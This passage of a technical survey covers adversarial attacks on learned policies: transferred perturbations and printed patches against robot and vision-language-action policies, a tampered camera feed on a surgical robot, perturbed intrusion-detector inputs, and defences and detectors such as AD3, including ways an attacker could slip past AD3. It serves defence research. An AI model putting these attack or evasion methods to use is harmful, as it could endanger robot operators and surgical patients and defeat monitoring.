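| VQ-BeT | 100% | 41% | 100% | 100% |

IBC resisted best, losing only 7 points, which is within the variation between runs. Kalra and colleagues suggest that its random search for an action helps, as does training that contrasts the right action with many wrong ones. The attack on IBC may instead have produced a poor pattern, but that seems less likely, because the same pattern cut LSTM-GMM's success rate to 11%, lower than any other transferred pattern did in this task. But the evidence for IBC's robustness comes from one easy task, because IBC almost always failed the harder ones even without an attack, moving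 the can in only 2% of attempts and never fitting the nut. The averages for Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT are also uncertain, with standard deviations of about 35 points over three seeds.

In the cube task, knowing the victim's algorithm and network design helped an attacker little without the victim's weights. A perturbation computed on a copy with different weights had no effect on VQ-BeT and almost none on Diffusion Policy. LSTM-GMM was vulnerable even to random noise, which lowered its success rate from 95% to 41%. A transferred perturbation of the same size lowered it to 11%, which is the reduction of "up to 88%" that Kalra and colleagues report for this task. Random noise therefore accounts for nearly two thirds of that fall.

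Transfer was much stronger in the harder tasks, and it depended on the policy that supplied the perturbation. Those from Diffusion Policy did the most damage to other kinds of policy:

| Victim | Can: random noise | Can: from Diffusion Policy | Nut: random noise | Nut: from Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla behaviour cloning | 72% | 1% | 64% | 4% |
| LSTM-GMM | 83% | 11% | 41% | 0% |
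| VQ-BeT | 93% | 50% | 68% | 22% |

In the can task, a perturbation from one LSTM-GMM left another with a success rate of 48%, and a perturbation from Diffusion Policy did far more damage. Diffusion Policy itself still fitted the nut in 87–93% of attempts under perturbations from the other four kinds of policy. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of policy they are targeting would therefore do well to start from Diffusion Policy. The main exception was VQ-BeT, which a perturbation from another VQ-BeT left with a success rate of 30% in the can task and 10% in the nut task.

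Transfer may look stronger on the harder tasks because they leave less room for error. A slightly misdirected arm can still lift a cube, but it won't fit a nut onto a rod. The transferred perturbation can therefore cause more failures in the nut task without distorting the actions more.

### A surgical robot with a compromised video feed

Jin and colleagues attacked policies running on real hardware, a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot, though the perturbation was still digital. In their scenario, an attacker on the network alters the camera images sent to the policy during remote surgery. The three policies had learned from 80 demonstrations of removing tissue fragments and 100 of suturing.

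The robot failed every trial under both the per-step attack (PGD) and the trained generator, whose changes look like shifts in brightness or contrast. The fixed perturbation was weaker, and did proportionally more harm in suturing, where successes fell from 18 of 30 to 6, than in tissue removal, where they fell from 25 to 11. Jin and colleagues point out that a small error in direction can misalign the needle or even snap it.

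The comparison between the generator and the fixed perturbation isn't quite fair, because the generator had no hard limit on how much it could change a pixel. In tissue removal, its images were less like the originals, scoring 0.68–0.81 for similarity on a scale where 1 means identical, against 0.94–0.95 for the fixed perturbation. The scores were closer in suturing, where the generator's images scored 0.94–0.95 for ACT and Diffusion Policy and the fixed perturbation's scored 0.97. The robot still failed all 20 trials under the generator, but succeeded in 4 of 20 under the fixed perturbation. Adapting to each frame therefore seems to have helped the generator, in addition to any benefit from having no hard limit.

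The generator was also better at pushing a joint in a chosen direction. In tissue removal, it shifted the joint's movement by 1.9–4.6% of its normal amount, compared with at most 0.7% for the fixed perturbation. These shifts are small, but they can add up when they all point the same way. In suturing, where the tissue resists the needle, even the generator shifted the movement by at most 0.7%.

The fixed perturbation had one advantage besides speed, in that observers took longest to notice it. But the robot strayed less from its normal path while the perturbation went unnoticed. Jin and colleagues measured a deviation of 11.7 mm under the fixed perturbation and 43.4 mm under the generator.

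The fixed perturbations transferred poorly. One computed on ACT had little effect on π0 in suturing, and one computed on the tissue-removal recordings had little effect on the same kind of policy in suturing. The generator transferred from ACT to π0, but not well from one task to the other. Jin and colleagues think a fixed pattern fails because it can't adapt to unfamiliar images. Kalra and colleagues may also have seen stronger results because their five policies share one type of image encoder, while ACT and π0 process images very differently.

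### Patches that transfer between vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models follow written instructions, so one model can do many tasks. Researchers have mostly attacked them with visible patches, because an attacker can place a patch in a room without breaking into the robot's software. Much of the testing uses LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks in four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The Long tasks have the most steps.

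Early patches depended heavily on the model they were computed on. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, tried to find one that would also work on models the attacker had never seen. They changed how the model represents the image and drew its attention to the patch, rather than pushing the robot towards particular wrong actions. They computed the patch on OpenVLA and pasted it over about 5% of the image, away from the objects the robot had to handle.

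They made two versions, one using an OpenVLA model adapted to the simulator and one using a model trained on recordings of real robots. They call the second "physical", but the victims in both were simulated. The table gives success rates averaged over the four suites.

| Victim | No patch | Patch from simulator-trained model | Patch from real-data model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0.5% | 2.75% |
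| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites together | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on each suite separately | 97% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92% | 86% | 83.5% |

OpenVLA-OFT is a fine-tuned descendant of OpenVLA, so most of this transfer is within one model family. Within that family, the new patch clearly improved on earlier ones, cutting the jointly trained model's success rate to 5.75%, compared with 41% for the best earlier patch. But π0, which has a different design and different training data, lost only 6 to 8.5 points. A patch of random noise lowered OpenVLA's success rate by nearly 5 points, so much of π0's small loss might come from having any unfamiliar patch in the image.

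When Lu and colleagues enlarged the real-data patch from 3% to 10% of the image, the separately trained models' success rate fell from 80% to 21%.

### A patch fitted to the opening of one run

*When Robots Obey the Patch* assumes that the attacker has plenty of training images but not the victim's weights. By contrast, the attacker in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) can use the victim's internals but sees only the first 10 to 40 frames of a run. The attack uses these frames to compute a patch that stays the same for the rest of the run, much as OSFW does in Atari. The patch covers about 3.5% of the image and is placed where most of the model's attention falls.

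The patch is therefore fixed over time but not universal across tasks. Against OpenVLA, it made the robot fail in the following shares of episodes:

| Suite | 10 frames | 20 frames | 30 frames | 40 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 33.4% | 70.4% | 73.8% | 72.4% |
| Object | 83.2% | 86.4% | 90.7% | 89.7% |
| Goal | 47.0% | 60.2% | 72.8% | 71.7% |
| Long | 71.0% | 73.8% | 86.6% | 89.1% |

Using more than 30 frames made the attack more effective only in the Long suite. In the shorter suites, waiting longer leaves less of the run to disrupt. The attack also worked on Hume, a model with a different design, whose average failure rate rose from 60% with 10 frames to 84% with 30.

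It isn't clear which episodes these percentages cover. Wang and colleagues define attack success as the share of episodes that fail, which would include failures the patch didn't cause. According to Lu and colleagues, OpenVLA normally fails in about 46% of episodes in Long. Yet Wang and colleagues report a failure rate of only 12% there for one of the older patches they tested for comparison. Either they left out episodes that fail even without a patch, or their copy of OpenVLA was much better. It is therefore safer to compare patches within their experiments than to compare their results with the success rates in other papers.

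Computing the patch from 30 frames took 47 to 53 seconds on an H100 graphics card. At OpenVLA's response time of about 160 ms, the robot would make around 300 decisions in that time, more than an episode allows in three of the four suites. Unless the robot waits, the patch would be ready only for a later attempt at the task. Tekgul and Marchal raised the same objection to OSFW, but it is more serious here. The attack makes more sense against a robot that repeats one job all day, since the attacker could use the start of one run to prepare for the next.

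### Where the patch lies can matter more than what is on it

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) place a 25 cm square patch on the simulated table, beneath an object the robot has to move. The simulator draws the patch from each camera's position, so it shrinks, tilts and disappears behind objects as a real one would. They computed the patch using only tasks from Long, on FastWAM, a "world action model" that combines choosing actions with learning how the scene will change. They then tried it on four other policies and all four suites.

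They also included controls that the earlier work lacked. The table gives average success rates for the better of their two patches on most of the policies. "Elsewhere" is the range over three tabletop spots unrelated to the task. The patch from Lu and colleagues was recomputed on FastWAM.

| Victim | No patch | Random pattern, under object | Lu and colleagues' patch, under object | New patch, under object | New patch, elsewhere |
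|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.25% | 48.75% | 32.5% | 73.25–85.75% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 81% | 36.75% | 81.25–91% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 74.5% | 38.75% | 74.75–90.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 66.25% | 50% | 78–87% |
| π0 | 93% | 76.25% | 49% | 26% | 50.5–82.5% |

For FastWAM, a random pattern under the object was more harmful than the optimised patch anywhere else on the table, even though the attacker had computed that patch from FastWAM's own weights. The patch's position alone made the robot fail a third of its tasks. A likely reason is that a patch under the object changes the background where the robot has to look, and the wrist camera sees it up close as the gripper comes down.

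The pattern still matters. LaWAM scored 36.75% with the new patch under the object, compared with 92.25% with a random patch there. The most effective patch by far combines a good pattern with a good position.

π0 had looked hard to attack from another model, but part of the difficulty was the size and position of the patch. In Lu and colleagues' own experiments, π0 still succeeded at least 83.5% of the time with their optimised patch. A random pattern under the object lowered the success rate further, and their patch, recomputed on FastWAM and placed in the same position, lowered it to 49%.

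The same patch left Cosmos Policy with a success rate of 7% in the Object suite and 74% in the Spatial suite. The attacker had used neither suite to compute the patch. Wang and colleagues also found Spatial the hardest suite to disrupt, using a patch fitted to 10 frames. They suggest that the robot can correct small errors before they grow because Spatial's movements are short and tightly constrained.

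Liu and colleagues also argue that the attacker can choose which object the robot fails to handle. In six tasks with two objects to move, they shifted the patch from beneath one object to beneath the other without changing its pattern. Over 300 episodes on five policies, the robots completed the whole task only seven times. In 265 of the 293 failures, the robot had already handled the first object successfully.

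So the patch did not completely disable the robot. But if the robot normally moves the first object before the second, errors that build up over time would also tend to spoil the second half of the task, wherever the patch was. One could distinguish between the two explanations by counting how often a robot still handles the second object when the patch is under the first.

### From the simulator to real arms

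A flat patch works best when seen from the front, so Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, used a textured sphere with a radius of 3 cm. They computed its texture using only the outputs of two models, π0 and RDT, in a simulator for two-armed robots. In tidy scenes, the sphere cut the average success rate over 13 tasks from about 60% to 27% for RDT and from 77% to 37% for π0. In cluttered scenes with changing light, both models' success rates fell from around 35% to 2%.

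Yang and colleagues treat the near-zero rates as a sign that models are more vulnerable in complex scenes. In percentage points, though, the drops were about the same in both settings for RDT and slightly smaller in clutter for π0. The rates ended near zero in cluttered scenes because they were lower there before the attack. The experiment is also a weaker test of universality than it sounds, because the attacker optimised the texture on the same two models used to test it.

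The sphere's effect depended on how many cameras saw it. π0's success rate in tidy scenes fell by 39.9 points when all three did, but by 18.6 when only one did. The wrist cameras mattered more than the overhead one, which again suggests that what the robot sees close to the object matters most.

Each of the four groups also tried its attack on a real robot, with very different amounts of evidence:

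| Test on a real robot | Victim | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, printed patch, bottle task | OpenVLA | 72% | 12% |
| Wang and colleagues, printed patch, toy task | OpenVLA | 58% | 8% |
| Yang and colleagues, sphere, five tasks | RDT | 43.2% | 17.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, sphere, five tasks | π0 | 60.2% | 28.4% |

Wang and colleagues have the most reliable figures, from 50 trials in each condition. They kept their 18 cm patch facing the camera on a stand, so the trials barely tested the effect of viewing angle. Yang and colleagues do not state the number of trials, but the sphere kept about four fifths of the effect it had in simulation. Lu and colleagues ran three tasks three times each, and the robot failed every time. Liu and colleagues report that both of their printed patches disrupted a real robot, but they give no success rates in the main text.

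These comparisons don't include a harmless object of the same size. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, a random pattern cut FastWAM's success by 33 points on average and by 51 points in Long. The falls of 50 to 60 points on a real arm are larger, but the optimised pattern may not be responsible for most of them. Putting a printed photograph on the same stand would be an easy way to find out.

It makes little difference to the person running the robot whether a carefully designed pattern or an unfamiliar square causes the failure, but it matters a lot to an attacker. Anyone can use an unfamiliar square without access to the model's weights, computing or expertise.

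### Network traffic is not a picture

An intrusion detector classifies each network connection as harmless or part of an attack. Its input is a record of the connection, which might list the duration, the number of packets and bytes in each direction, the protocol and the average packet size. To train a detector by reinforcement learning, researchers usually treat each record as a state and the label as an action, and reward correct labels. A universal perturbation is then one list of numbers that the attacker adds to every record.

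With images, almost any small addition gives another valid image. Network records have far stricter rules:

- A connection uses TCP or UDP, not 97% of one and 3% of the other, so the attacker can't make small changes to the numbers that encode the protocol.
- Packet counts are whole numbers and can't be negative.
- An intruder can send extra packets or wait longer, but can't remove the packets that carry out the attack, and has little control over the replies.
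- Some features follow from others. The average packet size, for example, must equal the number of bytes divided by the number of packets.

The last rule is the hardest for a fixed perturbation to satisfy. Suppose an intruder pads every connection with 10 packets totaling 2,000 bytes and lengthens it by one second. The table shows the effect on a short connection and a long one.

| Feature | Short connection | With padding | Long connection | With padding |
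|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 10 | 20 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Bytes | 5,000 | 7,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,002,000 |
| Seconds | 2 | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| Bytes per packet | 500 | 350 | 1,000 | 992 |
| Packets per second | 5 | 6.7 | 100 | 91.8 |

The same padding lowers the average packet size by 150 bytes in one connection and by 8 in the other. It raises the packet rate of the short connection and lowers that of the long one. A fixed change to the traffic can therefore affect records differently. If an attacker instead adds the same numbers to the features of every record, most of the resulting records describe connections that can't exist.

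Scaling can also make a large change look small. Detectors usually rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1. If the largest connection in the data carried a billion bytes, a bound of 0.01, which is small for a pixel, allows a change of 10 million bytes. An intruder with a 5,000-byte connection would have to send 10 million more bytes to make that change.

Perturbing the finished records requires write access to the detector's input. An attacker with that access, like one with access to an Atari agent's memory, could do simpler and more damaging things. A more realistic universal attack would be a fixed rule for sending traffic, such as the padding above. To test it, the experimenter would recompute every feature from the altered packets and check that the intrusion still works.

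### Why labelling records is a weaker test

Reinforcement learning is meant for problems where an action affects what happens next. Labelling recorded connections is not such a problem, because the next record is the same whatever label the detector gives. The value of action a in state s is

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ·E[V(s′)]

where R is the immediate reward and V(s′) is the value of the next state. If s′ doesn't depend on a, the second term is the same for every action and drops out of the comparison:

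Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = R(s,a) − R(s,b)

The intrusion detector's best action is the correct label, so the detector is a classifier trained by reinforcement learning. An attack on it is therefore close to the original universal perturbation attack on photographs.

The two difficulties that set policies apart from classifiers are also absent here. A wrong label never leads the detector into unfamiliar situations, so records from a dataset are a good guide to the inputs it will receive next. The effect of wrong actions on the return is also clear. If each correct label earns one point and accuracy falls from 95% to 75%, the detector loses 20 points per 100 records.

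The fooling rate can be misleading even as a measure of classification. Suppose 80% of the records are harmless and a perturbation makes an otherwise accurate detector label everything as harmless. The fooling rate is only about 20%, yet every intrusion gets through. A perturbation that makes the detector flag every record would have a fooling rate of about 80% and let no intrusion through, though it might overwhelm the staff with false alarms. An attacker needs to know the share of missed intrusions and the share of false alarms separately.

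In a real sequential test, the detector's decisions would change the traffic. The detector might block an address or choose which machine to inspect next. An intruder who got past it once could move on to other machines, so a single early mistake could do more damage than many later ones.

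## Defences and detection

An agent's owner can try to repair the input, train the policy to resist small changes, or watch the agent's behaviour for signs of an attack. Tekgul and Marchal tried all three against universal perturbations. They used two existing defences, Visual Foresight and SA-MDP training, for the first two approaches and their own detector, AD3, for the third.

### Acting on a predicted frame

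Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, proposed checking each frame against a prediction. They trained a second network on a million frames per game to predict the current frame from the last few frames and actions. The agent then runs its policy on both the observed frame x and the predicted frame x̂, and adds up the differences between the two action distributions:

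D = Σₐ |π(a|x) − π(a|x̂)|

If D exceeds a threshold, the agent treats the observed frame as perturbed and acts on the prediction instead. The owner doesn't need any examples of attacks to set this up.

Tekgul and Marchal rebuilt the defence for their DQN agents. It predicts each frame from the previous three. The table gives average scores over ten games with the defence on.

| Game and clean score | Bound | FGSM | UAP-S | UAP-O | OSFW | OSFW(U) |
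|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 21 | 0.01 | 21.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −19.7 | −21.0 |
| Pong, 21 | 0.02 | 21.0 | 9.4 | 5.3 | −19.7 | −20.5 |
| Pong, 21 | 0.05 | 21.0 | 7.6 | −14.1 | −20.0 | −21.0 |
| Freeway, 32 | 0.01 | 32.6 | 22.9 | 25.8 | 24.1 | 20.9 |
| Freeway, 32 | 0.02 | 32.6 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Freeway, 32 | 0.05 | 32.6 | 29.0 | 23.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

FGSM did not lower the agent's score, but the fixed patterns lowered it a lot. In Pong, with a perturbation bound of 0.01, the defence recovered about half of the lost points under UAP-S and UAP-O, and none under OSFW(U).

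A likely reason is that the pattern ends up in the prediction. Much of an Atari screen stays still, so a predictor can get most pixels right by copying them from earlier frames. Suppose the true value of a background pixel is 0.34 and the pattern adds 0.01. All three earlier frames then show 0.35, and the predictor outputs 0.35 as well. If this happens across the screen, the policy makes the same mistake on the predicted and actual frames, and D stays near zero. Even if D crossed the threshold, acting on the prediction wouldn't help. FGSM's perturbations, by contrast, change with the state, so those copied from earlier frames are less likely to fool the policy on the current one.

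This explanation is an inference that neither paper tests. Lin and colleagues argue that perturbed past frames hardly matter, because the attacker designed the perturbation to target the policy and not the predictor. But the predictor can still copy the perturbation into its predicted frames. They tested only perturbations computed separately for each frame, with a bound of 0.003. Tekgul and Marchal note that the defence depends on the predictor's accuracy and on the threshold. Measuring how much of a constant pattern reappears in the predicted frames could settle the question.

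UAP-S and OSFW(U) both use fixed patterns but had very different effects, so copying can't fully explain the results. OSFW(U) changes nearly every pixel by the full bound, while UAP-S stops soon after the action changes. If the predictor weakens the pattern a little, UAP-S may no longer cross the decision boundary, but OSFW(U) still could.

The middling Pong scores are also hard to interpret. The defended agent averaged 0.7 under UAP-S at 0.01, but in a separate count it lost none of its ten games. Every finished game of Pong has a winner, so ten wins would give an average of at least 1. Either some games stopped at a time limit or the two results come from different runs.

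### Training the policy to keep its choice

SA-MDP stands for state-adversarial Markov decision process, the framework in which Zhang and colleagues worked out the strongest possible attack. They also proved a limit on how much value that attack can take from an agent:

largest loss ≤ 2 · [1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · R_max · D_max

R_max is the size of the largest reward at any step. D_max is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action distributions for a state and for any allowed perturbation of it. The training method therefore adds a penalty when perturbations change the policy's output. For DQN, the penalty applies if some perturbation within the bound would give another action a Q-value higher than, or close to, that of the agent's preferred action.

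The inequality motivates the penalty but provides only a weak guarantee. With γ = 0.99, it multiplies D_max by about 19,800 · R_max, while no attack can reduce the discounted return by more than 200 · R_max. The inequality is therefore informative only if D_max is below about 1%.

The penalty covers every perturbation within the bound, including constant ones, so universal perturbations need no special treatment. The training offers no assurance against larger perturbations. Tekgul and Marchal tested published agents trained with a bound of 1/255, or about 0.004.

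| Game and clean score | Bound | FGSM | OSFW | UAP-S and UAP-O | OSFW(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 21 | 0.01 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Pong, 21 | 0.02 | −14.6 | −20.5 | −20.6 | −21.0 |
| Pong, 21 | 0.05 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.6 | −21.0 |
| Freeway, 30 | 0.01 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Freeway, 30 | 0.02 | 29.8 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 30.0 |
| Freeway, 30 | 0.05 | 21.1 | 20.9 | 21.1 | 21.1 |

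In Pong, the protection held at two and a half times the training bound but failed at five times. Tekgul and Marchal report that training for a larger bound led to poor performance, so the owner can't simply raise it.

Some of the protection at 0.01 may come from the input format. These agents see one frame instead of four, which makes UAP-S and UAP-O the same attack and reduces the input from 28,224 values to 7,056. The linear argument behind FGSM implies that the same bound shifts the output a quarter as far with this smaller input. An ordinary agent with one-frame input would have been a better comparison.

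The Freeway agent seems to hold up much better, but its score of about 21 at the largest bound is suspicious. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) reports that another robustly trained agent scored around 21 in Freeway by always moving forward, whatever it saw. The SA-MDP agent may have done the same. Moving forward is often the right choice in Freeway, so a pattern that forces this action lowers the agent's score fairly little.

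The scores near 30 may also be partly due to weak attacks. When Sun and Zheng attacked SA-MDP agents in Freeway with PA-AD, the trained per-step attacker, the score fell to 20.1 even at the training bound of 1/255, and to 9.5 at 3/255 (0.012). Tekgul and Marchal computed constant patterns from the defended agent's own network, and these did almost no damage at bounds of 0.01 and 0.02. But those patterns were designed only to change the agent's action, whereas PA-AD learns to lower the return. A constant pattern trained to lower the return might do more damage.

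### Perturbations during training

Adversarial training perturbs the agent's inputs while it learns. Zhang and colleagues found that simple versions often made training unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks. They cite an early attempt by Behzadan and Munir, which raised the Pong score under attack only from −21 to −5.

Another weakness of training on a universal perturbation is that the attacker can compute a new one for the retrained network. Tekgul and Marchal cite Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who found that retraining image classifiers only slightly lowered the fooling rate. Korkmaz also found that some adversarial directions from ordinary agents still harmed agents trained to resist perturbations.

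An agent's robustness also depends on the size of the perturbations used in training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents trained against one fixed size with agents trained against random sizes. Agents trained against one size were robust mainly at that size and did much worse against considerably smaller or larger perturbations. Training against random sizes gave wider protection, and a method that adapts the strength of the attack during training did best. These experiments fixed only the size of the perturbations, not their pattern, so they don't show what training on universal perturbations would achieve.

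### Watching the order of actions

AD3, short for action distribution divergence detector, doesn't look at the images at all. It relies on the agent's habits, such as how often it moves up twice in a row. Tekgul and Marchal set it up as follows:

1. The agent plays 12 clean episodes, from which AD3 estimates the probability of each action given the previous one.
2. The agent plays another 24 clean episodes. AD3 measures how far each one diverges from the learned probabilities and sets a threshold at or near the highest value.
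3. During use, AD3 updates the current episode's probabilities after every action. After a waiting period, it also starts measuring their divergence from the learned ones.
4. AD3 raises an alarm if the divergence stays above the threshold for most of a set time window.

The measure is the KL divergence. Suppose that after moving up, an agent normally moves up again 70% of the time, stays still 20% of the time and moves down 10% of the time. If an attack changes these shares to 95%, 3% and 2%, the divergence is

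0.95 · ln(0.95/0.70) + 0.03 · ln(0.03/0.20) + 0.02 · ln(0.02/0.10) ≈ 0.20

A normal variation, such as 72%, 19% and 9%, gives only about 0.001. A pattern that keeps pushing the agent towards one action should therefore be easy to notice.

AD3 needs a waiting period because the first few actions give very rough estimates. In Pong, it waits for 400 decisions and then uses a window of 200, so the earliest alarm comes after about 40 seconds. It detected all five attacks on all three Pong agents without a false alarm.

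In Freeway, AD3 raised no false alarms, and it caught every attacked episode in 12 of the 15 combinations of agent and attack. In the other three, it caught half of the episodes with OSFW against the PPO agent, 60% with OSFW(U) against the same agent and 80% with FGSM against the DQN agent. Tekgul and Marchal attribute the misses to some attacks changing as few as 20–30% of the actions in an episode. The missed OSFW(U) attacks did little harm because the PPO agent's return stayed high, but FGSM reduced the DQN agent's score to zero.

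Detection is harder in Breakout because an attacked game can end after only 112 decisions. AD3 therefore has to use a waiting period of 60 decisions and a window of 40, which makes its estimates rough. For the DQN agent, it caught four of the five attacks every time, but only 70% of its alarms were correct, or about four false alarms for every ten attacked games. It caught the fifth attack, OSFW(U), 20% of the time, and 20% of its alarms were correct.

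These are best-case results because Tekgul and Marchal chose the settings for each game and agent by searching for the best detection scores, and they don't report a separate test on attacks that weren't used in that search. They also ran only ten episodes per attack. If they also tested on only ten clean games, a detector that raises a false alarm in 26% of clean games on average would still have a 5% chance of raising none in the test.

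### Avoiding the alarm

AD3 assumes that the attacker perturbs the whole episode. Tekgul and Marchal acknowledge that an attacker could avoid detection by perturbing fewer states, but expect this to weaken the attack. How much it weakens depends on which states the attacker chooses. When Sun and colleagues limited their diffusion-based attack to the quarter of steps where the best and worst actions differed most in value, an undefended DQN agent in Pong still scored −20.8. Their attack generates a new false frame each time, so a stored pattern might be less effective. To time a stored pattern this way, the attacker would also have to read every state.

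An attacker could also exploit the waiting period. In Pong, they could apply the pattern for the first 400 decisions, about 27 seconds, and then stop. AD3 would still count those actions, but normal play afterwards would dilute them. An attacker with CopyCAT's action masks could also choose a target policy that behaves like the victim's. Tekgul and Marchal did not test either idea, though they mention luring the agent into a particular state to evade AD3.

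### When the agent can't stop

With AD3, the Pong agent lost no games under any of the five attacks, at bounds of 0.01 and 0.02, whereas the SA-MDP agent lost every game under the universal perturbations at 0.02. Tekgul and Marchal don't count a game as lost if the alarm comes before it ends, because the agent could suspend play, so the AD3 result shows that the alarms came in time rather than that the agent played better.

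Many agents can't stop mid-task. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers more than 500 metres in the 40 seconds AD3 needs in Pong, and a surgical robot may be holding a needle in tissue when the alarm comes. The owner then needs a fallback, such as a human operator or a controller that doesn't use the compromised camera. Tekgul and Marchal suggest combining AD3 with a defence that restores the agent's performance, and using AD3 after a failure to work out what went wrong. Visual Foresight could provide replacement actions, but its actions did not help in Pong under OSFW(U).

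AD3 also needs a finite set of actions because it counts pairs of actions. To use it on a robot that outputs joint forces, someone would first have to group the forces into ranges. The tests cover only games with discrete actions.

### Whether a constant pattern is easier to find

In principle, a defender can recover a constant pattern by averaging frames. Suppose a fixed camera watches a still background with random noise of 0.02 per pixel. Averaging 400 frames reduces the noise to 0.02/√400 = 0.001, so a pattern of 0.01 stands out when the average is compared with a clean reference image, and the defender can subtract it. Perturbations that keep changing direction would largely cancel out in the average. The method fails if the camera moves, if the defender has no trustworthy reference, or if the attacker switches between patterns.

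If an agent received only the differences between successive frames, a UAP-O pattern would cancel out, except where clipping at black or white distorts it. But anything that stands still would also disappear from the agent's input.

Recent measurements suggest that how easily a universal perturbation can be detected depends on what the detector looks for. In Pong, the universal pattern that Wang and colleagues used didn't change between frames, while the patterns from four earlier per-step attacks changed by an average of 4 to 17 per pixel, presumably on the 0 to 255 scale. A detector that looks for flicker would therefore miss the universal pattern. However, frames with the universal pattern looked least like the originals, with a similarity score of 0.34, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for the per-step attacks.

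Sun and colleagues found a similar contrast in Freeway with a fixed one-degree rotation. Successive frames differed about half as much as under a per-step attack with a bound of 15/255. But an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce clean frames, had a reconstruction error of 6.4 on the rotated frames and 4.4 on those from the per-step attack. The autoencoder check is more practical than a similarity score, which requires the clean frame.

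### Cleaning each frame

Sun and Zheng clean the input with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noisy images into clean ones. They train it on frames from undisturbed games. During play, the defence adds a little noise to the incoming frame and uses the model to produce several possible clean versions. The agent scores each action by its lowest Q-value across these versions and takes the action with the highest score.

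The table gives the range of scores under three per-step attacks with a bound of 15/255. The fast version uses a diffusion model that needs fewer steps.

| Defence | Pong, clean | Pong, attacked | Freeway, clean | Freeway, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-MDP training | 21 | −21.0 to −20.0 | 30 | 0 |
| Diffusion | 19.9 | 19.3 to 19.7 | 28.8 | 28.6 to 28.9 |
| Diffusion, fast version | 20.8 | 18.2 to 21.0 | 31.2 | 28.9 to 30.7 |

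Most of the benefit comes from the cleaning. Under PA-AD in Pong, the agent scored 18.8 with cleaning alone, −21 with cautious action selection alone and 19.3 with both. The defence also worked against perturbations well beyond the 1/255 bound that Sun and Zheng used in training.

None of these attacks used a universal perturbation. The diffusion model cleans each frame separately, so a constant pattern should be no harder to remove than a changing one. Sun and colleagues also tested DMBP, a diffusion defence that reconstructs the true state from earlier observations. If those observations all contain the same pattern, DMBP could have the same problem as Visual Foresight, but their main tests don't include that case. Their own attack, which shows the agent a realistic false picture, defeated both defences. In Pong, its two versions reduced the score to −20.6 and −21.0 with the first defence,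 and to −14.0 and −20.6 with DMBP.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Cleaning an agent's inputs can look more effective than it is if the defence is tested only against attackers who don't account for it. *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) tested denoising networks on five simulated control tasks. The networks helped when the attacker didn't know about them, but the agents did about as badly as undefended ones when the attacker could compute gradients through the networks.

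*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) reports a better result for a detector combined with a denoiser. An attacker who knew about both had to fool the policy and the detector at once. This made the attack harder, as did the somewhat random behaviour of the detector and the denoiser.

Luu and colleagues had more success with coarser inputs. One method rounds each sensor reading to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values, and another replaces the whole state with the nearest of many stored examples. Averaged over the five tasks, the second method improved performance by 50% even when the attacker knew about it, compared with 20% for rounding. But the loss of detail also reduced performance when there was no attack. In Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, the second method lowered the return from 6,859 to 4,785.

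Rounding may be less useful against a constant pattern than these results suggest. In Walker2d, Luu and colleagues rounded readings in steps of 0.1 and limited the perturbation to 0.05. If a reading varies smoothly, a constant shift of 0.05 leaves the rounded value unchanged half the time and moves it by 0.1 the other half, so the average shift is still 0.05. An attacker could also look for a harmful pattern by trying candidates in a simulator, which doesn't require gradients through the rounding step.

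The main tests of these newer defences do not include a fixed additive pattern. Sun and colleagues came closest when they tested the diffusion defence against a fixed rotation and a fixed shift. The agent kept most of its score under both.

Kalra and colleagues point out that robots trained from demonstrations have no reward signal and no simulator for trial and error, so defences that rely on either don't carry over directly. The SA-MDP penalty might carry over, because it needs only the policy's outputs for clean and perturbed inputs, and an owner could add it to the ordinary imitation loss.
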